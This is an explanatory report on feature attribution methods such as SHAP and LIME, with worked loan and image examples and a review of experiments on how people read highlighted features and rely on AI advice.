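# Feature attribution explanations as persuasive evidence in human-AI decisions

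## What a feature attribution is and how it enters a decision

A feature attribution is a set of scores showing how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output on one case. The features are whatever the model takes in, such as the words of a message, the regions of an X-ray or the entries in a loan file. Software that advises people often displays the scores beside its recommendation as coloured words, bars next to a table or a heatmap over an image. In this report, "highlight" means such a display, and "decision-maker" means the person who reads it and then decides.

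Attribution methods are part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Deep neural networks and other accurate models have too many parts for anyone to trace a prediction by hand, so an attribution gives a short account of a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the intended use with a doctor whose software predicts flu. An explanation highlights sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this with her medical knowledge before she accepts the prediction. Whether people use highlights this way is an empirical question, because a highlight can also change someone's judgement without improving it.

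### Scores that add up to an output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six attribution methods share one additive form. For a case *x* with *M* features, the model's output equals (or, for some methods, roughly equals) a baseline plus one contribution per feature:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

The baseline φ₀ is the model's expected output before it has any information about the case. Each φᵢ is positive if feature *i* raised the output and negative if it lowered the output.

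The difficulty lies in dividing the output fairly, because the effect of one feature can depend on which others the model already has. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deals with this by averaging. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves when feature *i* arrives. Then repeat for every possible order and take the mean:

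$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any set of features without *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee called these scores SHAP values and proved that no other additive attribution has three properties together: the scores sum exactly to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes but still depends on that feature at least as much as before. The proof covers only how the output is divided among features, not whether the model is right or whether a reader will understand the scores.

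### A loan file

In a hypothetical example, 20% of a lender's applicants default. A late payment appears in the files of 40% of defaulters and 10% of those who repay, and a stable job appears in the files of 40% of defaulters and 80% of those who repay. The two entries are independent within each group. The lender's model has learned these frequencies exactly, and it is assessing an applicant who has both a late payment and a stable job.

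The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Even chances give a log-odds of 0, and negative numbers mean repayment is more likely. In this model, having a late payment rather than a clean record multiplies the odds of default by six, which adds 1.792 to the log-odds. Having a stable job rather than none divides the odds by six, which subtracts 1.792. For a linear model whose features are treated as independent, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the average value. Across all applicants, 16% have a late payment and 72% have a stable job, so the score is 1.792 × (1 − 0.16) for the late payment and −1.792 × (1 − 0.72) for the stable job.

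| Part of the output | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average over all applicants) | −1.70 |
| Late payment | +1.51 |
| Stable job | −0.50 |
| Total | −0.69, a default risk of 33% |

The stable job's score is a third of the late payment's, even though both change the odds by the same factor. Most applicants have a stable job, so having one sets this applicant only slightly apart from the average. A Shapley score therefore differs from a feature's weight of evidence, which is how much observing the feature should change the log-odds.

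Other defensible methods give different attributions. Late payments and unstable jobs tend to occur together because both are more common among defaulters, and a calculation that accounts for this gives +1.64 for the late payment and −0.63 for the job, with the same total. In probability, the baseline is 19.7%, the late payment adds 23.4 percentage points and the job subtracts 9.8. On this scale, each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added, so these figures are averages over both orders. The late payment adds 25.3 points if it comes first and 21.5 if it comes after the job.

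LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many variants of the case by removing features at random, runs the model on each variant, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients of this local surrogate are the scores. Because the variants are a random sample, the scores have sampling error, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined as one source of uncertainty in LIME. The original method fits the surrogate to probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting it to log-odds instead, which suits a linear model better but makes the scores less directly related to the probability that a user cares about.

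Suppose that removing an entry from the loan file means the applicant has no late payment, or no stable job. LIME fitted to log-odds would then return +1.79 and −1.79, so the two features cancel, whereas one Shapley value is three times as large as the other. Both results describe the model correctly. They differ because LIME here compares the file with one that lacks the entry, while the Shapley calculation compares it with the average applicant.

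### From scores to a highlight

A loan officer's screen might show the Shapley scores as a long red bar for the late payment and a short green one for the job. If the application were a letter, the sentence about the missed instalment would be shaded deep red and the sentence about the permanent contract pale green. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches, scores each one, and colours it by its score. Ribeiro and colleagues used bars and coloured words for text. For photographs, they showed the patches that counted towards a class and greyed out the rest.

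Each format leaves out some information. LIME limits how many words or patches it scores, and a picture that keeps only supporting patches leaves out counter-evidence. Bars often appear without the baseline, which matters in the loan file. The two bars sum to about +1.0, towards default, but the total is −0.69 because the baseline is so low. If the system predicts the more likely outcome, its recommendation is "will repay", even though the largest bar on the screen points towards default.

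### The order of events in a decision

A decision with AI advice has up to four steps. A loan officer, for example, reads the file and forms an initial judgement, sees the AI's recommendation, sees the highlighted features, and makes the final decision. Experimenters borrowed this outline from research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a typical case, participants made a first prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation, and then predicted again. Because the prediction and explanation appeared together, either could have caused a change of mind.

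Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of seeing an AI's answer from the effect of seeing an explanation. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles with a missing panel, answering first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. In one block the explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that influenced a neural network called DCNet; in the other it was a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large language model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. If the experiment had not measured accuracy between the answer and the explanation, it would have shown only a rise of nearly 12 points,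 which could have been credited to the explanation. The averages combine heatmaps and written rationales, so they do not establish that heatmaps alone raise confidence.

Some studies randomly assign people to see the recommendation with or without a highlight, then compare the groups without recording a first judgement. Cohen and colleagues also used this design, with 100 new participants in five groups. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. With only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the heatmap. Comparing groups also doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

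Recording a first judgement before seeing the AI's output changes the behaviour under study. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an ensemble of eight convolutional neural networks. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%. The second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI, and was no more accurate than the first (90% against 91%). The AI supplied flags and confidence scores but no highlights, so the study tested only the effect of when radiologists saw its output.

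People sometimes hold on to a first answer less firmly. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who first made their own estimate then moved it, on average, about halfway towards the AI's. Part of the difference may be that people can adjust an estimate on a scale slightly, but can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no diagnosis.

Designers have also used a first judgement to reduce over-reliance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) classes it as a "cognitive forcing" design, meant to make people think before they accept advice, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply presenting explanations. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), with 130 participants, those who tried a task before consulting generative AI outperformed both those who had the AI throughout and those who had none. Results from studies that ask for a first judgement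 may therefore not carry over to an office where the recommendation and the highlight are on the screen when the file opens. This limits much of the literature, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) used a first judgement. Only four used simultaneous display, and some of those also used a first judgement.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

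Over-reliance is following the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. For the loan file, where the recommendation is always "will repay", the possibilities include these:

| Outcome | Officer's first judgement | Officer's final judgement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant defaults | Will default | Will repay | Over-reliance; the officer gave up a right answer |
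| Applicant defaults | Will repay | Will repay | Over-reliance by the final judgement, though the AI may have changed nothing |
| Applicant repays | Will default | Will default | Under-reliance; the officer kept a wrong answer |
| Applicant repays | Will repay | Will default | Under-reliance, perhaps because of the red bar |

Raees and Papangelis call classifying reliance by the final judgement the traditional view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows a stricter approach, which counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first answer and infers nothing from cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. This excludes cases where the two agreed by coincidence, but it also excludes the last row of the table, in which an officer first agrees with the recommendation and then changes her mind because of the highlight.

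Grading reliance by outcome at all faces a further objection. One in three applicants with this file will default, so outcome grading counts an officer who always accepts "will repay" as over-relying one time in three, even though no other rule based on these two entries would be right more often. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes a separate notion, strategy-graded reliance, which counts deferring to the AI as appropriate when the AI is expected to perform better than the person. By that standard, the officer made no mistake. Outcomes still matter for comparing displays over many files, but a single default is poor evidence that someone trusted the AI too much.

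### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful or the model is right. The bars of +1.51 and −0.50 are faithful, given the comparison with the average applicant. Suppose a designer finds a long red bar awkward beside "will repay" and shows only the stable job, in bright green. This display fits the recommendation and will seem sensible to many officers, but it hides the feature with the larger score.

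Conversely, a highlight can look absurd as an argument but be useful because it exposes what the model has picked up. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out data, yet LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

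Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending, since the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe a fictional text heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would find heatmaps that mark content words more convincing, follow the model more often when it was right, and so make better decisions, although every heatmap misrepresented the model's reasoning. Better decisions therefore cannot prove faithfulness. Human ratings cannot prove it either, because people who could already tell how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

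Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an experiment on the model can test an explanation, for example by erasing the features with high scores and watching the output. In the loan file, replacing the stable job with no job raises the risk from 33% to 75% and reverses the recommendation. Replacing the late payment with a clean record lowers the risk to 8% and leaves the recommendation unchanged, even though the late payment has the larger Shapley score. The tester therefore has to consider the sign of each score and what replaces the erased feature. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

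### Explaining in order to inform and explaining in order to convince

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), a short position paper with no experiment, gave the field terms for the difference between these two aims. Herman called an explanation method descriptive if it matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it matches the model less closely to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or habits of thought. Simplification therefore counts as persuasive. Herman's example is an analyst who cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can read it. LIME's limit on the number of words is also a simplification of this kind.

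Herman asked when it becomes unethical to alter an explanation to make it more persuasive, but did not condemn simplification itself. Herman worried that if researchers rank methods by how well people like or understand the results, the methods ranked highest will be those whose explanations match users' expectations, even mistaken ones, and later researchers will copy them. One remedy Herman suggested was to build the descriptive explanation first and simplify it in a separate step, so that anyone can measure what was lost in simplifying.

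Later papers took up the distinction in different ways. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treated "persuasibility" as a quality to measure, often by comparing a highlight with the words or regions that human annotators had marked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objected that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), researchers still commonly evaluate explanations on plausibility and faithfulness, and measure plausibility through human ratings or similarity to human explanations.

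*Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) observes that feature attributions mostly aim to describe, whereas readers often take free-text explanations as persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that content, structure and style are easier to vary in a narrative than in an explanation made of features. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), users of a fake-review detector found sentences more convincing than highlighted words, which seemed arbitrary to them and took more work to interpret.

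A highlight meant to describe can still persuade. Persuasion here means any shift in the decision-maker's judgement that the highlight causes, whether or not the shift is warranted. The loan officer who turns down the applicant because of the red bar has been persuaded, even though the display is accurate.

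## How people interpret highlighted features

Before the highlights can affect her decision, the loan officer has to judge from the red and green bars how much each entry mattered to the model. She may then infer which answer the model favours. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly with students and online workers rather than professionals. Participants' interpretations generally followed the scores, but they also depended on the length of a word, the colour of the words beside it, and what participants would have looked at themselves.

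### Rating a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people a sentence with a red background behind each word, where deeper red meant a higher importance score. They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. The task is simple because readers should need only the colour to answer.

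In the main study, 50 crowdworkers each rated one word in each of 150 sentences from online reviews, giving 7,500 ratings. The researchers presented the highlights as the work of a model that judged whether a review was positive or negative, but they drew the scores at random, which made each word's colour independent of the word itself. With a real model, "amazing" would usually be deep red, so a high rating could come from either the colour or the word.

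No shade of red has a correct rating, so the researchers could not count errors. Instead, they fitted a statistical model (a generalized additive mixed model) that represents each rating as a sum of curves, one for each factor such as colour or word length, and adjusts for people who generally rate high or low. Colour had by far the largest effect, but five other factors also affected the ratings. Their curves would have been flat if readers had used only the colour. The researchers then repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and again with 60 new English-language participants and scores from a real sentiment model. They computed those scores with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up how the output responds as the input changes from a blank baseline to the actual text.

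| Factor | Effect on ratings in the main study | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Rose up to about 8 characters, then fell | Yes, levelling off at about 15 characters | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Lower in longer sentences | Yes | No |
| Position in the series of 150 | Rose throughout the session | Yes, levelling off about halfway | No |
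| Colour rank within the sentence | Lower when other words were redder | No | Yes |
| Emotional tone of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | Not tested | No |

Schuff and colleagues suggest that word length has an effect because a longer word has a larger patch of colour behind it. The effect of rank suggests that people compare shades within a sentence instead of judging each against a fixed scale. One participant rated the pale word "Best" at 2 because the other words were a deeper red.

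The effect of emotional tone matters more for the purpose of highlights, because it suggests that people partly answered the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. One participant acknowledged that the AI had coloured a full stop red but rated it only 3 out of 7, because they could not see why a full stop would matter. Yet a highlight is often most useful when it marks something that should not matter. For example, the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on the word "Posting", and a reader who discounts words that seem irrelevant could overlook that fault.

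Schuff and colleagues report most effects as curves and test statistics, not as points on the rating scale. In the main study, the test statistic was 729 for colour and between 1.6 and 4.4 for the other five factors. These figures measure how clearly an effect stands out from noise, not its size, but colour also has by far the largest effect in the fitted curves. The effect of capitals in the German study can be converted to rating points. A word in full capitals scored 1.91 units higher than a lower-case word on the statistical model's internal scale, where neighbouring ratings are about 1.7 units apart, so full capitals raised the rating by roughly one point out of seven. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.96. A capital first letter, which every German noun has, added about a quarter of a point.

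### The colour of the next word

If a heatmap colours "New" deep red and "York" pale pink, a reader may not judge the two scores separately, because the words form a phrase. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested this with the same rating task on 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values for a fact-checking language model. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia.

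When words were shaded red according to random scores, a redder neighbour outside a word's phrase made the word look less important, which psychologists call contrast. A redder left-hand neighbour within the phrase made the word look more important, which is called assimilation, as long as the word had a medium shade. For example, a deep red "New" made "York" look more important. Right-hand neighbours within a phrase had no detectable effect.

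The pattern differed with SHAP scores, where only right-hand neighbours within the phrase had a significant effect, with assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium ones. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because SHAP scores of nearby words depend on one another, while random scores do not. The smaller sample may also have contributed, and two of the three significant effects with random scores were borderline (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). The two experiments make it likely that neighbouring colours affect how people read a word, but designers can't use them to predict the direction of the effect. Jacovi and colleagues call their study a proof of existence and question whether text highlights should keep scoring single words.

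In both groups, ratings again depended on word length and on how many sentences a person had already seen, but sentence length no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.43 and p = 0.98). Of the irrelevant factors in the table, only word length affected ratings in all five samples.

### Two attempts to correct the display

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in their third study. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences as an ordinary heatmap, 50 as a heatmap with adjusted colours, and 50 with a bar above each word. Bars have a fixed top and bottom, and word length does not affect how much area is coloured.

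The adjusted colours came from the statistical model of the main study, which can predict how important a word with score *s* will look in its actual context *x*. The researchers compared this with the prediction for the same score in a neutral reference context:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *u* is the predicted impression of importance. A positive *b* means the word will look too important, so the program makes its red slightly paler, and a negative *b* means the reverse. Changing one word's colour alters the colour rank of the others, so the program adjusts the words one at a time and repeats the process many times in ever smaller steps. In a sentence containing "many thanks", it weakened the colour of "thanks" and strengthened that of the other words until almost all the predicted bias had gone.

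Bars removed the effect of word length, leaving the fitted curve almost exactly flat. They also lowered ratings overall by about 0.4 of a point, estimated with the same kind of conversion as for capitals. The adjusted colours raised ratings by about 0.7 of a point and replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting. With these colours, ratings stayed level through the session, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success, but position in the series had no significant effect on ratings of the ordinary heatmap in this study either, so there was little to correct.

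Most of the other distortions remained under both remedies. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from ranking words against each other, because bars supply a fixed scale, but people still did so. Designers can keep long words from seeming more important by showing the scores as bars outside the text, but readers will probably still judge each bar by the bars around it.

### Using scores to work out the AI's answer

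Rating one word takes less thought than making sense of a whole set of scores. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people combine scores to work out what an AI predicted, a task known as forward simulation. Participants saw five features of a case and had to say which of two labels the AI had given it. The cases came from public datasets on wine quality, personal income and forest cover. The AI was a small neural network for wine and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for the other two. The scores came from LIME for wine and income and from SHAP for forest cover.

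The researchers compared two displays. The signed version showed each feature's attribution as a bar towards one label or the other. The unsigned version set any score that didn't support the AI's answer to zero and showed the remaining scores without indicating which label they supported. In the loan file, where the recommendation is "will repay", an unsigned display would show a bar for the stable job and nothing for the late payment.

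Twenty undergraduates thought aloud as they worked. With unsigned scores, they used three strategies:

- **Matching on the important features.** Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values. One recalled that wines high in alcohol and sulphates had been Label 2.
- **Mental summing.** Others used experience to guess which label each feature favoured, then weighed the bars against each other. One participant thought that high sulphates favoured Label 2 but chose Label 1 because the remaining bars outweighed them.
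- **Matching on the pattern of importance alone.** A few ignored the values of the features. One had a rule that if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, the wine was type 1. This goes wrong because a feature can be important when it is high and also when it is low, with opposite effects on the answer.

Some participants stopped using the unsigned scores. One said that predictions based on them were sometimes wrong, and went back to watching a few features that seemed to matter in general, as people did when they had no scores.

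When the scores were signed, all the participants added them up. They often looked only at the longest bars and turned to the short ones when the case was close. One participant judged that there was more blue than red. Adding the scores works if the display includes everything that belongs in the sum. The study's screens had an "Others" row for the remaining influences. The loan officer's screen has no such row and no baseline, so adding up its two bars would give her the wrong answer.

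### Accuracy and the simulated reader

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online, after turning away another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each person completed two sessions of 10 training cases with feedback, followed by 36 test cases without feedback. People assigned to a display saw it for half of the test cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they correctly identified the AI's answer.

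| Display | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw scores | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Unsigned scores on screen | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Signed scores on screen | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Trained with unsigned scores, tested without | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| Trained with signed scores, tested without | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |

The high figures for signed scores need careful interpretation. The scores sum to the model's output, so anyone who can compare red with blue can usually name the label without knowing anything about forests. The last row, which shows accuracy after the scores were removed, is a better test of whether people learned how the model behaves. On income and wine, they kept some advantage over people who had never seen scores. On forest cover, their accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, no better than that of people who had never seen scores.

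CoAX itself is a computer model of the reader. It turns each strategy from the think-aloud study into a procedure with a few adjustable settings. For strategies that rely on memory, a remembered case counts for more if it resembles the new one and if the person saw it recently:

$$S = \frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two cases on the features that the strategy uses, α sets how quickly resemblance fades with distance, and Δ*t* is the time since the person saw the case. A case seen four times as long ago therefore counts half as much. The simulated person chooses a label with a probability equal to that label's share of the total. For mental summing, the probability of choosing label 1 is

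$$P(\text{label 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\zeta \sum_r a_r y_r}}$$

where *aᵣ* is the length of the bar for feature *r*, *yᵣ* is +1 if the person thinks the feature favours label 1 and −1 otherwise, and ζ sets how decisively the person follows the sum. The average fitted value of ζ was about 2.8. If two bars of 0.6 and 0.3 point in opposite directions, a simulated person with that value sides with the longer bar 70% of the time.

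The researchers fitted every strategy to each participant's answers and kept the one that described them best. With unsigned scores, mental summing was the most common strategy, at 37–39% of sessions depending on the dataset. Matching on the important features accounted for 18–37% and matching on importance patterns for 3–7%. In another 22–35%, people answered as though there were no scores. With signed scores, summing best described every participant except those whose answers best fitted random guessing. Overall, about 14% of participants appeared to be guessing.

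Simulated participants closely reproduced the differences between conditions, with a correlation of 0.988 between their accuracy and that of real people. The correlation overstates the match because the researchers took the settings and the mix of strategies from the same people whose results they were reproducing, and because a correlation ignores any constant gap between the two groups. On the income data, the simulated participants were less accurate than the real ones in all five conditions, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

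Generic machine-learning models are a harder comparison for CoAX. In every condition, CoAX assigned higher probability to people's individual answers than a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model or a small neural network did. But CoAX also has several settings to fit, and the results were mixed on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each one. With unsigned attribution scores, CoAX had a BIC of 25.8, against 27.0 for its best rival (lower is better). With signed scores, it had a BIC of 25.7, against 21.3 for the neural network. The think-aloud study is still direct evidence that people add up signed bars, but the quantitative test does not show that CoAX's version of that process best describes their answers.

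### Comparing the AI's map with one's own

A heatmap over a photograph shows which parts of the image supported the model's answer, and the viewer has to work out what that answer might be. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people do this in two stages. Before seeing the map, they expect the AI to give the same answer they would. They then compare the AI's map with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and favour the answer whose map is most similar.

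Bayes' rule combines the two stages. For a picture *x*, a map *e* and a possible label *c*, the person's belief that the AI chose *c* is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior, *P(c | x)*, is the person's guess at the AI's answer without the map. The likelihood, *p(e | c, x)*, measures how well the AI's map fits the label *c* in the person's eyes. Yang and colleagues borrowed its shape from a classic finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard, that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off roughly exponentially as the things become less similar:

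$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}_c)}$$

In this formula, λ sets how steep the fall is, and sim*c* is the similarity between the AI's map and the map *mᶜ* that people would draw for label *c*. The researchers calculated it as the cosine similarity over all pixels *i*, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that do not overlap:

$$\text{sim}_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, m^c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m^c_i)^2}}$$

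A hypothetical photograph of a bird on a fence is divided into four patches: the bird, two stretches of fence, and the sky. The AI has labelled it either "bird" or "fence". A viewer thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI chose "bird", because she would choose that label herself. To explain "bird", she would highlight only the first patch, (1, 0, 0, 0), and to explain "fence", the two middle ones, (0, 1, 1, 0). The AI's map is (0.5, 1, 1, 0), which highlights the fence more strongly than the bird. In this example, λ is 3.

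| | "Bird" | "Fence" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of the AI's map to hers | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Likelihood | 0.41 | 2.53 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Belief after seeing the map | 33% | 67% |

The map has reversed her guess about the AI. With only two labels, the calculation is simpler in log-odds, because everything except the difference in similarity cancels:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \lambda\,(\text{sim}_{\text{bird}} - \text{sim}_{\text{fence}})$$

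Her log-odds for "bird" start at 1.10, and the map lowers them by 1.83 to −0.73. The formula also implies that some maps can leave her log-odds unchanged. If the labels were "sparrow" and "finch", she might mark the same patches for both, and the two similarities would be equal whatever the AI highlighted. Because similarity always lies between 0 and 1, no map can move her log-odds by more than λ.

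### The experiment with 89 images

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, had classified, 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed whether the AI had chosen the true label or one alternative. The alternative was the AI's answer if it had been wrong, or a label it often confused with the true one if it had been right. One group of 41 people saw only the photograph, and their guesses supplied the prior. Another group of 46 also saw a map. To make each map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the network's confidence in its answer high.

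Two further groups drew the comparison maps, with 65 people outlining what mattered for the true label and 72 for the alternative. The researchers had excluded anyone whose outlines strayed far from the average, including 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label, so the maps in the theory's calculations represent a consensus rather than what any one viewer would draw. The true-label group was told to enclose the named object, while the other group was told to enclose what they believed a robot had attended to.

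People without a map expected the AI to choose the true label 73% of the time, in line with the idea that they project their own view onto it. The researchers' regression gives the average proportion of people who correctly guessed the AI's answer:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 33% | 47% |
| AI was right | 86% | 83% |

Maps made people 14 percentage points better at noticing that the AI had erred. Even with the map, however, people guessed a mistaken AI's answer correctly slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance. When the AI was right, the map did not help and may have made people's guesses slightly worse, presumably because the network sometimes relied on regions that people would not have chosen. For 33 of the 89 images, people guessed the AI's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

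On average, maps improved guesses by 8 percentage points, but the AI had got two-thirds of the images wrong. If the averages in the table held elsewhere, maps would make people worse overall at predicting any AI that was right more than about 82% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide because it depends on a three-point loss, which is small and may be noise. Still, the calculation shows that an average benefit measured mostly on errors will not carry over to an accurate system.

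The theory predicted well which images people would get right. Across the 89 images, the rank correlation between the predicted and observed proportions of correct guesses was 0.86, though Yang and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance. Part of that agreement probably comes from the prior, because even without a map, people did far better on images that the AI had classified correctly. But the full theory also predicted better than the prior alone, which is a stronger test of its account of how people read maps. When the researchers left out one image at a time, fitted λ to the others and predicted the missing one, the full theory had a smaller squared error (a difference of 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.024). It also did better than versions that compared maps pixel by pixel or dropped the steady exponential decline. The researchers had registered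 these predictions, so there is good evidence that people compare the AI's map with their own expectations, at least for photographs of everyday objects. They did not test text or tables.

### Predicting the AI and deciding the case

Participants in all of these experiments answered questions about which word mattered to the AI or which label it chose. A decision-maker usually sees the AI's recommendation next to the highlight, but she has to judge whether that recommendation is right.

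Predicting the AI's answer and choosing the right answer are different tasks, and a person can be good at one without being good at the other. The viewer who infers from the map that the AI said "fence" has predicted it correctly, but she still has good reason to answer "bird" because she can see the bird. Someone who adds up signed bars can name the AI's answer equally well whether it is right or wrong, so skill at prediction doesn't protect against over-reliance. Conversely, a loan officer could make good decisions by knowing which kinds of applicant the model misjudges, even if she could not reproduce its output for a particular file.

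People may also read highlights differently depending on the task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues expect that people who must decide a case could prefer different strategies from people who only predict the AI's answer, and they leave this for future experiments. A decision-maker might read the marked words as a summary of the case or as evidence for one answer, and might give a marked feature more weight in her own judgement. If she also compares the highlight with what she would have marked herself, as Yang and colleagues' participants appear to have done, a highlight that matches her expectations could make a wrong recommendation look sound. None of these experiments could detect this, because none asked people to decide a case.

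## What a highlight is evidence of, and how strong it is

A loan officer who sees a long red bar beside an applicant's late payment could conclude that the model relied on the late payment, that its recommendation is wrong, or that the applicant will default. A highlight can be excellent evidence for the first conclusion without giving her any reason to believe the other two.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviews 32 papers that tested machine explanations on people, and sorts every measure of understanding in them under one of these three hypotheses.

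| Hypothesis about | Example in the loan file | Term in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the model used | The late payment raised the model's estimate of the risk | Model decision boundary |
| Whether the recommendation is right | "Will repay" is the wrong answer | Model error |
| What is true of the case | The applicant will default | Task decision boundary |

For a yes-or-no question, the last two rows are equivalent once the officer has seen the recommendation, because if "will repay" is wrong, the applicant will default. They differ when there are more than two possible answers. For example, a radiologist who realises that the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia is wrong still has to find out what the patient has.

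Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between learning about the model and learning about the case by imagining an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with the sports category. It can't tell whether the connection makes sense, so it learns nothing about which articles concern sport or when the model makes mistakes. A human reader makes that judgment without noticing, because she already knows what basketball is.

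Sometimes what a reader infers from a highlight makes them doubt the model's answer, as when they see that Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

### Summary or supporting evidence

Even a claim about what the model used can mean different things. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguishes two readings of marked words in a text. On the summary reading, the marked words are a summary of the text that was chosen before the model had an answer, and the model based its answer on them alone. On the evidence reading, the model reached its answer first, perhaps using other words too, and the marked words support that answer.

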